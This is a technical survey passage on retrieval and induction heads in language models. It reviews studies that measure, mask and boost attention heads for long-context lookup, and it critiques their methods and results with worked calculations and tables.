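Wu and colleagues averaged their scores over hundreds of tests, which could hide changes from one token to the next. Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) applied the same two conditions to each generated token separately in *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic*. Their needles were random strings of characters, so the models couldn't have seen them in training.

In Llama 3.1 8B, an average of 13 heads copied the needle at each step, but 238 of the model's 1,024 heads did so at least once. Lin and colleagues compared the heads active at each step with a fixed list of the 20 heads that scored highest on average. They measured the overlap with the Jaccard index, which is the number of heads in both sets divided by the number in either. The index ranged from 0.18 to 0.46 across five models, and they conclude that a fixed list misses much of the copying.

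The Jaccard index makes the overlap look smaller than it is, because the two sets differ in size. If 13 heads are active and all of them are on the list of 20, the index is only 13/20, or 0.65. For an average step, the number of active heads on the list, $o$, follows from

$$\frac{o}{13 + 20 - o} = 0.35$$

which gives about 8.6. The same estimate for the other models is similar:

| Model | Active heads per step | Jaccard index | Estimated number on the fixed list |
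|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 13.0 | 0.35 | 8.6 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 9.7 | 0.31 | 7.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 20.2 | 0.46 | 12.7 |
| Llama 2 13B | 6.2 | 0.21 | 4.5 |
| Phi-4-mini | 6.1 | 0.18 | 4.1 |

So about two thirds of the heads that copy at a typical step are already on the fixed list. Lin and colleagues also tried a list of 100 heads, and the index for Llama 3.1 8B fell to 0.12. With 13 active heads and a list of 100, the index can't be higher than 0.13, so the longer list contains nearly all of the active heads. Lin and colleagues instead take the low index as a sign that even a longer list leaves most of them out.

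Their results fit an account much like Wu and colleagues' own, in which a stable pool of perhaps 100 heads does nearly all the copying and different heads are active at different times.

Masking the heads active at each step destroyed Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy, while masking an equal number from the fixed list did less damage. This result was almost inevitable, because the experimenters first let the model choose its token, saw which heads were copying it, and then masked exactly those heads. The heads on the fixed list were chosen without that information.

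Lin and colleagues found that the model's final vector at one step also predicts which heads will copy at the next, with a correlation of 0.93 on the best-matching combination of features. Some of this correlation may only reflect whether the model is in the middle of reciting the random string. Tracking the heads brought a modest gain when they were used to select passages for a question-answering task. Compared with using a fixed set of five heads, choosing five anew at each step raised Llama 3.1 8B's F1 score from 0.51 to 0.56, raised three other models' scores by less than 0.02, and lowered Llama 3.2 3B's.

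### Training on the heads

If copying heads matter for long texts, strengthening them should help. Ma and Okazaki (2026) tested this in *From Interpretability to Performance* with a method called RetMask. For each of many ordinary user requests, they generated one reply from the normal model and one from the same model with its retrieval heads masked. Then they trained the model to prefer the normal reply.

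Llama 3.1 8B's average on HELMET, a broad set of long-text tasks, rose from 46.4 to 48.7 at 128K tokens. Requests in the training data averaged only 64 tokens, and replies about 500. Retrieval scores also rose by an average of 0.05 in the heads that had been masked, but barely rose in the others.

About half of the gain wasn't specific to retrieval heads. Llama reached 47.5 when the worse reply came from a smaller model and 47.2 when it came from a model with other heads masked. Masking retrieval heads therefore added between 1 and 1.5 points over these alternatives.

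The largest gain was in summarization, from 27.8 to 33.5, but training with other heads masked raised that score to 34.6. The score for ranking passages by relevance rose from 13.7 to 18.2, whereas all the comparison methods lowered it. The score for writing with citations rose from 3.1 to 5.3, and the score on the recall tasks, which resemble needle tests, barely changed from 95.1. Recall had little room to improve, but the gain in ranking suggests that these heads do more than repeat words, or that training on the contrast also improved whatever directs them. Ma and Okazaki didn't test NoLiMa, which could have helped show whether the benefit extends to needles without shared keywords.

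Qwen3-8B gained 0.9 points at 128K, slightly less than it did with randomly chosen heads masked (1.1), although random masking made it worse at the shorter lengths. Two Olmo 3 models gained about half a point at 64K. Ma and Okazaki's explanation is that copying in Llama is concentrated in a few strong heads, so masking them produces much worse replies to learn from, whereas in Qwen other heads can take over. They masked 40 heads in Llama and 79 in Qwen, after lowering the threshold to 0.05 for Qwen. Their explanation is a reasonable guess but not an established pattern, because they tested only four models and couldn't compare one of them directly.

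### Position encoding and other designs

To prepare a model for longer texts, developers often slow the rotation in RoPE, the position encoding that QGPM adjusts, by raising a setting called the base. Bayram (2026), in *Does Rope Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?*, asked whether this prevents retrieval heads from forming:

| Model | RoPE base | Retrieval heads | Share of all heads |
|---|---|---|---|
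| Llama 2 7B | 10,000 | 42 | 4.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 500,000 | 47 | 4.6% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 500,000 | 87 | 8.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1,000,000 | 59 | 7.5% |

The model with the lowest base has the fewest retrieval heads, so a high base doesn't seem to prevent them. The table also can't show that a higher base produces more heads, because the models differ in many other ways and two with the same base have very different counts. Masking OLMo's 87 retrieval heads lowered its accuracy on a needle test from 100% to 0%, while masking 87 random heads had no effect.

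Bayram's more useful experiment disabled parts of heads. Setting the 32 slowest-rotating of 128 dimensions to zero in the retrieval heads cut accuracy from 100% to 18%, while zeroing 32 random dimensions left it at 98%. Zeroing the slowest dimensions in non-retrieval heads from the same layers had no effect. The effect went in the same direction in all five models tested this way. The slow dimensions still give a consistent signal between distant tokens, so this is causal evidence about how the heads reach the needle, not only about what they copy. However, the needle was a secret passphrase and the question asked for "the secret passphrase", so the match was fully literal.

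Bayram's retrieval heads differ somewhat from Wu and colleagues'. Bayram counted a head as a retrieval head if its attention at the start of the answer peaked anywhere in the needle, whether or not it landed on the word about to be written. A stricter copying score produced a rather different list. For Qwen, the two lists had a Jaccard index of 0.22, so just over a third of the heads on each list were also on the other. For OLMo, the share was a little under two thirds. Which heads count as a model's retrieval heads therefore depends a good deal on the method used to find them.

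The share of heads that pass also depends on the model's design. Tokui and colleagues applied the copying score and the 0.1 threshold to their 0.6-billion-parameter models, counting only the heads that can attend to the whole text. The models with narrow heads had about 7 retrieval heads and those with the widest had 6, but the second group had only a quarter as many heads in total, so the share rose from 7% to about 26%. Since the number of retrieval heads varied less than the share, the 3% to 6% in Wu and colleagues' models may have more to do with how many heads those models had. Most of the retrieval heads were already there before the long-context training, as Wu and colleagues had found for larger models.

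Results from the OlmPool models seem to contradict all this. In *Cracks in the Foundation*, Bertsch, Soldaini and colleagues (2026) trained these 26 models, each with about 7 billion parameters, on the same data but with small differences in design. The models' scores on HELMET at 32K tokens ranged from 29.9 to 56.4, but their retrieval-head scores were all very low and differed little between the good models and the bad ones.

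Bertsch and colleagues suggest that models trained on only 150 billion tokens may be too weak to show retrieval heads reliably, or that some other mechanism may govern long-context ability early in training. Results from Tokui and colleagues count against the first explanation and make the second less necessary. Their models were less than a tenth the size and had seen only 100 billion tokens in their main training, yet several heads in each passed the copying test.

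The difference may come from how each group measured attention. Wu and colleagues checked whether the needle token got more of a head's attention than any other token, while Bertsch and colleagues measured how much attention each head gave the needle as the model wrote its reply. In a text of many thousands of tokens, a head can give the needle token 5% of its attention, more than any other token gets, and so pass the first test while scoring very low on the second.

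## Heads that copy words and heads that copy meanings

Wu and colleagues' score counts only exact copies. A head that attends to "pommes de terre" and helps the model write "potatoes" would score zero, although it passes on the words' meaning.

In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) looked for such heads in four open models: Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B, OLMo 2 7B and Pythia 6.9B. They concluded that models copy text by two routes at once. Token-level induction heads, described earlier, copy one token at a time, while concept-level induction heads copy whole words as units of meaning. The idea of two routes comes from psychology, where one theory holds that readers have one route for sounding out letters and another that goes straight from a word to its meaning. One patient whose sounding-out route was damaged read "canary" as "parrot".

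### Telling the two kinds apart

The researchers score both kinds of head on a string of random tokens that appears twice. For the token-level score, they save one head's output at the position just before a token in the second copy. They then run the model on an altered text whose first half contains different tokens, so there is nothing to copy, and insert the saved output at the same position. The score is how much this raises the probability of the correct next token.

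For the concept-level score, a name or phrase of several tokens follows the random string. Take "waxwing", which the model splits into "w", "ax" and "wing". The researchers insert the head's output just before "w" but measure the probability of "ax", one position later:

$$\text{concept score}(h) = \text{average of } \left[P(\text{ax} \mid \text{output of } h \text{ inserted}) - P(\text{ax})\right]$$

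The text already supplies the "w", so a head scores only if it carries forward something about the rest of the word, not just the next token. The average covers 1,024 names and phrases.

A head could also pass this test by copying several tokens at a time, whether or not they form a word. Feucht and colleagues checked for this by replacing the words with random tokens, and the largest effects were at least three times smaller than with words.

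Few heads rank near the top on both scores. The scores are uncorrelated in Llama 3 and negatively correlated in the other three models. When the next word is "windowpane", token-level heads attend to its first piece, "window", while concept-level heads attend to its last piece, "ane", whose vector can contain information about the whole word.

Single heads have tiny effects, however. The top concept-level head in Llama 2 raised the probability of the second token by 0.11 percentage points, roughly ten times the effect of the next head. The heads below it are ranked by very small differences, so disabling many heads at once gives stronger evidence.

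### Disabling each set

Feucht and colleagues gave the models a numbered list of ten words and a second list with, for example, their English translations. The second list stopped at "10.", and the model had to supply the last word. Other versions asked for synonyms, antonyms or exact copies, and one used strings of random tokens as nonsense words. The researchers disabled heads by fixing their outputs at an average value. In Llama 2 7B, the two sets of heads had nearly opposite effects:

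| Task | Token-level heads disabled | Concept-level heads disabled |
|---|---|---|
| Copying nonsense | Fails | Unaffected |
| Translation, synonyms, antonyms | Unaffected | Accuracy drops |
| Copying English words | Unaffected | Unaffected |

General damage to the model can't explain this pattern, because each ablation leaves intact the task that the other one breaks. The model can still copy English words after either ablation, since the remaining route can copy them.

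The separation is less clean in other models. In OLMo 2, disabling concept-level heads also hurt nonsense copying, and in Pythia, disabling token-level heads also hurt translation. Feucht and colleagues suggest that the two routes may still be partly fused in Pythia, which was trained on 0.3 trillion tokens, while the others were trained on at least 2 trillion. In Llama 2, disabling concept-level heads hurt translation less when the French words were only one token long.

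The drop in translation has another possible explanation. In both Llama models, the top concept-level head is also the top function vector head, which passes on which task the model should perform. Without it, the model might still have the word but lose the instruction to translate it.

A second experiment helps to separate the two. The researchers saved the outputs of 80 concept-level heads while Llama 2 translated "child" from Spanish to Italian. When they inserted these outputs while the model was translating a different word from Japanese to Chinese, it wrote the Chinese word for "child". Inserting the outputs of function vector heads instead could change the output language without changing the meaning, though not for every set of languages. So the concept-level heads, as a group, carry meaning. The effect was strongest with 80 heads, about 8% of the model's total, so it isn't confined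 to a few heads.

### Paraphrasing instead of copying

With 32 token-level heads disabled, the models altered text they were asked to copy. In a sentence from Nabokov's *Pale Fire*, Llama 2 kept the opalescent light and the fiery orb but dropped "not without pleasure" and changed "in many cases" to "many times". Llama 3 rewrote a four-line Python loop as a single line that did the same thing.

These are selected examples, and Feucht and colleagues chose 32 heads because that number showed the effect best. Without its token-level heads, a model doesn't reliably express the right meaning in different words. The other three models failed to produce equivalent code. Pythia's version of the Nabokov sentence added a claim that the comments were generally true, and OLMo 2 wrote none of the words in a list it was asked to repeat.

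Two studies from 2026 still support the basic distinction. He and colleagues also conclude that copying exact tokens and extracting a concept require different computations, based on the cases where Qwen3-8B gave another name for the same person. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026) looked for both kinds of head in a task where the model must use the right pronoun for a person instead of repeating the most recent one. Disabling a small set of concept-level heads caused large drops in accuracy.

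### What "semantic" means in other papers

Other researchers have given similar names to heads that they selected in quite different ways:

| Name | What qualifies a head |
|---|---|
| Concept-level induction head | It makes later tokens of a word more likely before the model reaches the first |
| Semantic induction head | It attends to one item and raises the score of a related item |
| Semantic retrieval head | It attends to any part of the answer span while the model writes the answer |
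| Retrieval-transition head | It attends most to the needle word that the model is translating |

The second name is the oldest. In *Identifying Semantic Induction Heads to Understand In-Context Learning*, Ren, Guo and colleagues (2024) studied relations such as "used for", which links a pen to writing. A head qualifies for this relation if it attends to "pen" at least 2.2 times as strongly as to any other token and its output favours "writing" over the other words in the text. The researchers tested seven such relations in InternLM2-1.8B, a small model with 384 heads, and found 5 to 15 qualifying heads for each. They also tested three grammatical relations, such as the one between a verb and its object.

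This seems similar to NoLiMa's task, where a model has to link an opera house to Dresden, except that the related word must already be in the text, and NoLiMa's needle doesn't contain "Dresden". Ren and colleagues replaced the entities in their test texts with single capital letters, so a sentence about pens and writing would become one about, say, B and F. The model could then learn the relation only from the surrounding words, while NoLiMa's link comes from knowledge stored in the weights. Their score combines where a head attends with what it would write, and doesn't measure whether the model's answer depends on that head.

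"Semantic retrieval heads" come from work on saving memory. A model stores the keys and values of every token it has read, and Lin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *CompressKV*, use a few heads to decide which tokens it can discard. They considered the copy-paste score too strict for choosing those heads. Their own score adds up a head's attention to the whole answer span $A$ at every step where the model writes one of its tokens:

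$$\text{score}(h) = \sum_{t:\,y_t \in A}\ \sum_{j \in A} a_{t,j}$$

Here $y_t$ is the token written at step $t$, and $a_{t,j}$ is the head's attention to token $j$. The head from the earlier example, which puts 40% of its attention on "sandwich" and 41% on the first token of the text, gets no credit under the copy-paste rule but at least 0.40 under this one. Attention to "eat" would also count.

This formula doesn't test for meaning, though. A head would score well if it always attended to the next word of the needle, or if it spread its attention evenly over the answer.

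The score does find heads that matter. Masking the top 30 heads by this score in Mistral 7B lowered accuracy on a needle test by about 74%, while masking the top 30 copy-paste heads lowered it by about 12%. The test was Kamradt's, and its sandwich question is highly literal. The result therefore shows that the copy-paste score misses important heads even in literal retrieval, but it provides no evidence about paraphrase.

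CompressKV discards tokens before the model starts its answer, based on what the selected heads attend to from the last eight tokens of the prompt. Llama 3.1 8B retained 90% of its needle accuracy with an average of only 256 tokens kept per layer. So some of these heads must attend to the needle before there is any partial answer to continue, at least when the question repeats the needle's words.

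The fourth name comes from *Identifying Crucial Attention Heads for Multilingual Language Models* (Patel, Trivedi and colleagues, 2026), which put an English needle in an English haystack and had the model answer in German, Chinese or Swahili. Another language model matched each word of the answer to its source in the needle, and a head's score rose when its attention peaked on that source. For German in Qwen2.5-7B, only 2 of the top 15 heads on this test were also among the top 15 copy-paste heads, though the overlap rose to 28 of the top 50.

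This test removes most of the shared words. The German question about what to do in "Peking" shares only the word "in" with the English needle about Beijing. But the score measures a head's attention while the model writes its answer, so a head can get a high score by translating a sentence that other heads have found.

Patel and colleagues then masked 25 heads of each kind, but tested the models on ordinary tasks that each used one language and no long texts. Llama 3.1 8B's average on school mathematics fell from 60.7 to 6.7 without the retrieval-transition heads and to 38.9 without the copy-paste heads. Part of that difference may come from incoherent output. When Qwen2.5-7B answered German exam questions, 64% of its failures were incoherent text with the retrieval-transition heads masked, compared with 13% with the copy-paste heads masked. On one set of reading questions, which are closer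 to a lookup, Llama's score fell from 41.8 to 31.7 without the retrieval-transition heads and to 37.0 without the copy-paste heads.

### Carrying a meaning is not finding it

In Feucht and colleagues' experiments, the model can always find the right place by matching exact tokens. The random tokens before "waxwing" appear in both halves of the text. In the vocabulary lists, the "10." at the end of the prompt matches the "10." beside the foreign word. These heads have an OV circuit that writes meaning, but the experiments don't show whether their QK circuit can find a place by meaning.

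Some heads also seem to do the reverse, copying exact words but choosing where to copy from partly by content. In *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models*, Oskin (2026) examined Mistral 7B on 2,048-token passages from novels. Thirteen of the model's heads find an earlier occurrence of the current word and copy what followed. A simple program can do the same by choosing the occurrence whose preceding words match best. In about a tenth of the cases, the heads were right where the program was wrong, and in about four fifths of those, the words just before the current and earlier occurrences didn't match at all. The heads had often chosen a passage from the same scene. However, they were choosing only among repetitions of one word, and Oskin considered no other kind of match.

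Oskin also ran a long-context test that is much closer to NoLiMa. The needle gives a seven-digit code for something, such as a cat, and three decoys give codes for other things in the same format. The question either repeats the word or only describes the thing, as "the pet" would describe the cat. The far needles were about 32,000 tokens back for Mistral and 128,000 for the Llama models:

| Model | Description, 1,000 tokens back | Description, far back | Exact word, far back |
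|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 95% | 7% | 89% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 89% | 9% | 94% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 99% | 0% | 94% |

Feucht and colleagues found concept-level heads in Llama 3 8B, so the closely related Llama 3.1 8B presumably has them too. If so, having such heads isn't enough for a model to find a described needle at 128,000 tokens. The 70B model gives the cleanest comparison between distances, because the 8B model's near and far tests used different filler text.

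When Oskin changed the needle's position encoding to make it appear much closer to the question, Mistral answered 24 of 25 questions that used the exact word but only 1 of 25 that used the description. Having the model name the thing first worked far better because it restores the literal match. This raised Llama 3.1 8B from 13 correct answers out of 81 to 61.

Oskin's conclusion that distant reads depend on exact words is too broad for language models in general. Oskin's three models are from 2023 and 2024, and GPT-5 answered every one-hop question in Banerjee and colleagues' NoLiMa tests at about 240,000 tokens. Oskin didn't disable any heads in this comparison, so the failures can't be traced to either route.

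No one appears to have tested NoLiMa with concept-level heads disabled, although the experiment would be simple. Token-level heads could still copy the character's name, so if concept-level heads only copy words, disabling them should barely reduce accuracy on either the direct question about the opera house or the one about Dresden. If they help find the needle by meaning, accuracy should fall much more on the Dresden question, and the gap should widen in longer texts. Asking both questions in a short text as well would show whether the model could still connect the opera house to Dresden.

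## Query-focused retrieval heads

On NoLiMa, the hard step is connecting the question to the needle. A head that helps with this step should attend to the needle while the model is still reading the question. Zhang, Yin and colleagues looked for such heads in *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking* and named them QRHeads. They argue that the copy-paste score can miss heads that find a passage through paraphrase or reasoning.

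### Scoring the question's attention

The method needs a prompt with the question after the context, so that every question token can attend to all of it. It also needs a label for the passages that contain the evidence. A head's QRscore is the share of attention that goes to those passages, averaged over the question's tokens:

$$\text{QRscore}(h) = \frac{1}{|q|} \sum_{i \in q}\ \sum_{j \in G} a_{i,j}$$

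Here $q$ is the set of question tokens, $G$ is the set of tokens in the relevant passages, and $a_{i,j}$ is the head's attention from token $i$ to token $j$. The QRHeads are the heads with the highest average score over a set of example questions.

Take an invented question with three tokens, "Who visited Dresden", and a passage that begins "Yuki spent a week in Dresden". The table gives the attention that each question token pays to the whole passage in two heads:

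| Question token | Head A | Head B |
|---|---|---|
| Who | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| visited | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| Dresden | 0.60 | 0.03 |
| QRscore (average) | 0.24 | 0.03 |

Suppose the model then writes "Yuki" while Head B's attention peaks on "Yuki" in the passage and Head A's peaks on the first token of the text. Under the copy-paste rule, Head B gets credit for a copied token and Head A gets none, so Head B ranks above Head A instead of below it.

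Head A's uneven pattern is expected with causal attention. At "Who", the model hasn't processed the rest of the question, so the head's query can't contain anything about Dresden. Averaging over all the tokens therefore lowers the score of a head that acts only near the end of the question. A head that gave the passage 0.24 of its attention from every token would get the same score as Head A, although it would be unlikely to be responding to the question's topic.

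QRscore doesn't require the model to write an answer or the dataset to contain one, so Zhang and colleagues could use more natural data than needle tests provide. They took 70 questions from LongMemEval, which tests chat assistants' memory with about 115,000 tokens of past conversation per question. Each of the 70 asks for something the user said in a single conversation. Wu and colleagues had used only three needles to find their copy-paste heads.

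A head also can't raise its QRscore by continuing a copy, because the model hasn't started one. But it can still raise its score by matching words, because QRscore measures only where the question's tokens attend, whatever the reason. "Dresden" occurs in both the invented question and the passage, so token matching could account for Head A's 0.60. In Kamradt's sandwich test, an induction head could follow the shared words along the needle as the model reads the question.

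### Masking QRHeads

When Zhang and colleagues masked the top 32 QRHeads in Llama 3.1 8B, about 3% of its 1,024 heads, the model failed a needle test almost completely. Masking the top 32 copy-paste heads did much less harm, even though those heads had been selected using needle tests and the QRHeads using chat histories.

The contrast was weaker in Qwen2.5-7B. Masking 16 QRHeads hurt performance more than masking 16 copy-paste heads, but the gap narrowed with 32 of each.

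These results don't establish that QRHeads find the needle and copy-paste heads copy it. A head that attends to the needle during the question may also attend to it during the answer, and masking it for the whole run removes both contributions. Masking it only at the question's tokens would show whether finding the needle depends on it. The needle test also relies heavily on literal matching, so the experiment doesn't show whether the results hold for needles that share no keyword with the question.

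The two sets of heads overlap considerably. In Llama 3.1 8B, 8 of the top 32 QRHeads are also among the top 32 copy-paste heads, and 32 of the top 64 are on both longer lists. If the lists were unrelated, the expected overlaps would be

$$\frac{32 \times 32}{1024} = 1 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{64 \times 64}{1024} = 4$$

so both are eight times what chance predicts. Zhang and colleagues emphasize the smaller overlap as a sign that the heads have distinct roles, but half of the longer list is hard to dismiss.

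Detection methods give somewhat different lists when run on different samples. When Zhang and colleagues found QRHeads with three separate samples of 128 questions from Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, any two lists of 64 heads for Llama had 51 to 53 in common. The QRHead list shares only 32 heads with the copy-paste list, so the two sets are distinct but related. Some of the difference comes from the data, since the QRHeads were found using conversations and the copy-paste heads using needles.

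QRHeads found on one task also seem to matter for others. In *Different Heads, Same Fragile Tasks*, Anand, Ilanyan and colleagues ranked QRHeads separately for eight tasks of extracting facts from companies' annual reports. In each of three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, disabling the top heads for one task also hurt performance on most of the others. However, disabling the heads for a given task wasn't consistently destructive across models.

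### A search engine made of attention

Zhang and colleagues built a search method, QRRetriever, from these heads. The model processes the whole text and the question once, and QRRetriever scores each passage by the average attention it receives from the question through the selected heads (16 in the smaller models, 32 in Llama 3.1 70B). Some passages attract attention whatever the question is, so the method subtracts each passage's score when the question is just "N/A". The model then processes the question again with only the highest-scoring passages.

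They tested this on the rest of LongMemEval and on CLIPPER, where a model has to check a claim about a book with 23 chapters on average. Recall in the table is the percentage of relevant passages that a method selected, when it could choose five rounds of conversation in LongMemEval or three chapters in CLIPPER. Accuracy is the percentage of questions that Llama 3.1 8B then answered correctly:

| Method | LongMemEval recall | LongMemEval accuracy | CLIPPER recall | CLIPPER accuracy |
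|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 57.5 | 48.8 | 74.6 | 37.9 |
| Contriever (embeddings) | 62.7 | 52.6 | 60.2 | 28.2 |
| Stella (embeddings) | 63.9 | 50.9 | 83.3 | 38.8 |
| Attention from all heads | 78.2 | 58.4 | 89.9 | 43.8 |
| QRRetriever | 85.6 | 59.5 | 93.7 | 46.5 |

On both datasets, QRRetriever also raised this model's accuracy by more than 10% over using the full text. But attention from all 1,024 heads already beats both embedding models. Choosing the right heads improves recall by another 7 points on LongMemEval and 4 on CLIPPER, but accuracy by only 1 to 3 points.

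Finding the evidence doesn't guarantee a correct answer. On the CLIPPER benchmark, Llama 3.2 3B found 94.6% of the relevant chapters when it could choose five. It answered 24.4% of the questions correctly from those five chapters, slightly fewer than the 25.2% it got from the whole book. Llama 3.1 70B found 98.2% of the relevant chapters and answered 74.1% of the questions correctly. Zhang and colleagues suggest that small models are limited more by generation than by retrieval.

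A model's attention can also contain information that its written output lacks. RankGPT, another method in the comparison, asks the model to write out a ranking of the passages. With Llama 3.1 8B, that ranking put only 2.1% of LongMemEval's relevant passages in the top five, while the same model's QRHeads put 85.6% there.

Larger models don't always have better QRHeads. Recall on LongMemEval rose from 76.5 in the 3B model to 85.6 in the 8B model, then fell to 77.5 in the 70B model. On CLIPPER, recall rose with each increase in model size.

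*Query-focused and Memory-aware Reranker for Long Context Processing* (2026) describes a reranker that builds on this method. It is trained on the attention of 16 QRHeads in Qwen3-4B, selected using 1,000 questions about stories.

### The scoring rule or the data

QRHeads are identified using a different scoring rule and different texts from those used to find copy-paste heads. Zhang and colleagues separated the effects of these two differences by also applying QRscore to needle tests.

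They measured the effect on LongMemEval and on BEIR, a collection of search tasks in fields such as medicine, finance and news. For BEIR, the model reranks 200 passages selected by BM25. The score, nDCG@10, runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when relevant passages appear near the top of the first ten. In the main BEIR test, the model received the passages in BM25's order, which scores 38.4 by itself. QRRetriever with Llama 3.1 8B raised this to 49.7, while using attention from all heads gave 48.5.

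For the next comparison, the researchers shuffled the passages so that their order gave nothing away. Apart from the row for all heads, each row uses 16 heads, and only the way of choosing them changes:

| Heads | Llama 3.1 8B, BEIR | Llama 3.1 8B, LongMemEval recall | Qwen2.5-7B, BEIR | Qwen2.5-7B, LongMemEval recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random heads | 37.5 | 59.8 | 19.9 | 57.2 |
| All heads | 42.8 | 73.2 | 22.6 | 67.1 |
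| Copy-paste heads | 43.4 | 81.5 | 27.4 | 70.7 |
| QRscore on needle tests | 46.8 | 83.4 | 30.9 | 79.7 |
| QRscore on Natural Questions | 47.5 | 83.9 | 31.9 | 80.2 |
| QRscore on LongMemEval | 47.1 | 85.6 | 32.1 | 83.2 |

Most of the gain on BEIR comes from changing the scoring rule. With Llama, switching from the copy-paste score to QRscore while keeping the same kind of data adds 3.4 points, and switching to natural questions adds another 0.7. With Qwen, the gains are 3.5 and 1.0 points.

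On LongMemEval, the data used to find the heads seem to matter more than the new rule. For Llama, the best QRHeads beat copy-paste heads by 4.1 points, and the new rule accounts for only 1.9 of those points. Those QRHeads were found using LongMemEval itself. Heads found with Natural Questions beat heads found with needle tests by just half a point in both models, so most of the remaining gain comes from choosing heads on the dataset used for the test, and little comes from using natural text in general.

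The copy-paste heads do surprisingly well here. Their recall of 81.5 for Llama is far above that of either embedding model, even though they were chosen only for copying words into answers. Many of them evidently also attend to the evidence during the question, as the overlap between the lists suggests. In both models, random heads do about as well on LongMemEval as BM25, which gets 57.5, so a head doesn't have to be specialized to give some indication of where the evidence is.

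Text length has a modest effect on the choice of heads. On LongMemEval at 128,000 tokens, QRHeads found in 32,000-token texts had recall 0.4 points lower than heads found at the full length. On a mix of two BEIR tasks, they scored 3.3 points lower.

### Boosting what the heads attend to

Good search results show that attention from the question contains useful information, but they don't establish that the model fails because it lacks that information. In *DYSCO*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied QRHeads while a model wrote its answer, then intervened.

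One diagnostic task gives Qwen3-8B a long list of connections between points and asks for a route from one point to another. The evidence is chained, but each point on the route has only one outgoing connection, so the model can find every step by literally matching the current point's name and reading off the next one. Accuracy on a single step still fell from over 90% in short lists to about 20% at 32,000 tokens.

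The QRHeads still ranked the correct connection in the top 5% in most steps, even where the model usually gave the wrong one. But the correct connection's share of attention fell sharply, roughly in line with accuracy. Softmax allows this because additional tokens can reduce the correct item's share without any one of them receiving more attention than it does.

However, the top 5% includes more connections as the list grows. If 4,000 tokens hold 100 connections, the top 5% is five of them, while at 32,000 tokens it is 40 of 800. The correct connection could fall from fifth to fortieth place and still count as in the top 5%, so the heads' ranking may have deteriorated more than this measure shows.

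The DySCO method tries to restore the lost attention. Before each new token, it does the following:

1. It runs the model far enough to obtain the QRHeads' attention, which in Qwen3-8B means up to the middle layers, and mixes this with their attention at earlier steps.
2. It selects the smallest set of tokens that together receive about 95% of that attention, up to a maximum of 8,192 tokens.
3. It adds a constant, $\log \beta$, to the score of every selected token in all the model's heads, then runs the model in full to choose the next token.

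If the selected tokens had a share $a$ of some head's attention, the added constant changes it to

$$\frac{\beta a}{\beta a + 1 - a}$$

With $\beta = 3$, for example, a share of 3% becomes 8.5%. Within each head, the method boosts all selected tokens by the same factor, including those from any distractor, so it can't correct a QRHead that attends more to the wrong passage.

The method improved accuracy on whole routes at most lengths:

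| Model | 4K | 8K | 16K | 32K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 57 | 45 | 19 | 1 |
| Qwen3-8B with DySCO | 65 | 51 | 33 | 2 |
| Qwen3-32B | 80 | 67 | 32 | 21 |
| Qwen3-32B with DySCO | 79 | 71 | 46 | 33 |

At 16,000 tokens, Qwen3-8B scored 19 normally and 20 when random heads selected the tokens, so the gain depends on the QRHeads. Sharpening attention uniformly across all tokens raised the score to 25, and selecting the tokens once and keeping them for the whole answer raised it to 23. A fixed selection becomes outdated because the relevant tokens change as the model moves along the route.

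The choice of heads mattered less on more realistic tasks. Qwen3-8B scored 43.4 on LongBench v2, a set of difficult questions about long documents, with inputs of up to 64,000 tokens. DySCO raised this to 51.2 with QRHeads and 47.0 with random heads, so random heads produced almost half of the gain. At 128,000 tokens, DySCO with QRHeads raised scores by 6.7 points on LongBench v2 and 3.5 on CLIPPER. DySCO also slowed answer generation from 6.1 to 3.6 tokens per second in one measurement with 100,000 input tokens.

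This is a different kind of causal evidence from masking. QRHeads can attend to relevant text that the rest of the model underuses, and giving that text more weight prevents some errors. But at 32,000 tokens, Qwen3-8B had only 2% accuracy on the route task even with the boost, so either diluted attention to the right connection isn't the whole problem or the boost was far too small to fix it.

### Matching words or meanings

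Ye and colleagues describe QRHeads as capturing semantic lookup rather than exact copying. The evidence that these heads do not copy exactly is stronger than the evidence that their lookup is semantic, because a head can find a passage without copying from it and still rely on words the passage shares with the query.

BEIR is a poor test of this because BM25 picked the candidates. A passage that shares no words with the question would almost never be among the 200 given to the model. LongMemEval and CLIPPER have no such filter, but neither removes shared words. BM25 alone finds 57.5% of the evidence in LongMemEval with five selections and 74.6% in CLIPPER with three.

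QRHeads find much more than BM25, so they must respond to something it ignores, but they could still be doing a better form of word matching. BM25 ignores word order, for instance, so it can't distinguish a question about the user's sister from one about the user if both contain the same words. The lead over Stella is better evidence of semantic retrieval, since embeddings are meant to compare meanings. But Stella encodes each passage separately, while Llama also processes the earlier conversation, which may show who "she" is. Sorting the existing results by how many words the question and passage share would take little work and help test the semantic description. If QRHeads kept their lead on the pairs with the fewest shared words, that description would be much better supported.

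Zhang and colleagues also point out that they found the heads using single-hop questions, yet the heads work well on multi-hop ones, which is evidence that they carry over to new tasks. But "multi-hop" here means chained evidence, with several relevant passages in the text. If a user asks how many museums they visited this year, each relevant message may contain the word "museum", and the heads could then find them all with the same match. They wouldn't have to follow a link from one message to the next or supply a fact such as where an opera house is. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they don't fully understand the mechanism behind QRHeads.

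Links between passages do seem to cause some trouble. Yan, Murawaki and colleagues (2026), in *Re3Rank*, argue that a question often lacks the names needed to locate its evidence. For a question about where a film's director was born, the director's name may appear only in the first relevant passage. They had Qwen3-4B write out its reasoning after reading the question and up to 50 candidate passages, then measured attention from that reasoning instead of from the question. The table gives average recall over nine benchmarks, before any training for the task:

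| Attention from | Top 1 | Top 3 | Top 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The question | 41.14 | 69.16 | 77.06 |
| The written reasoning | 41.15 | 71.73 | 79.60 |

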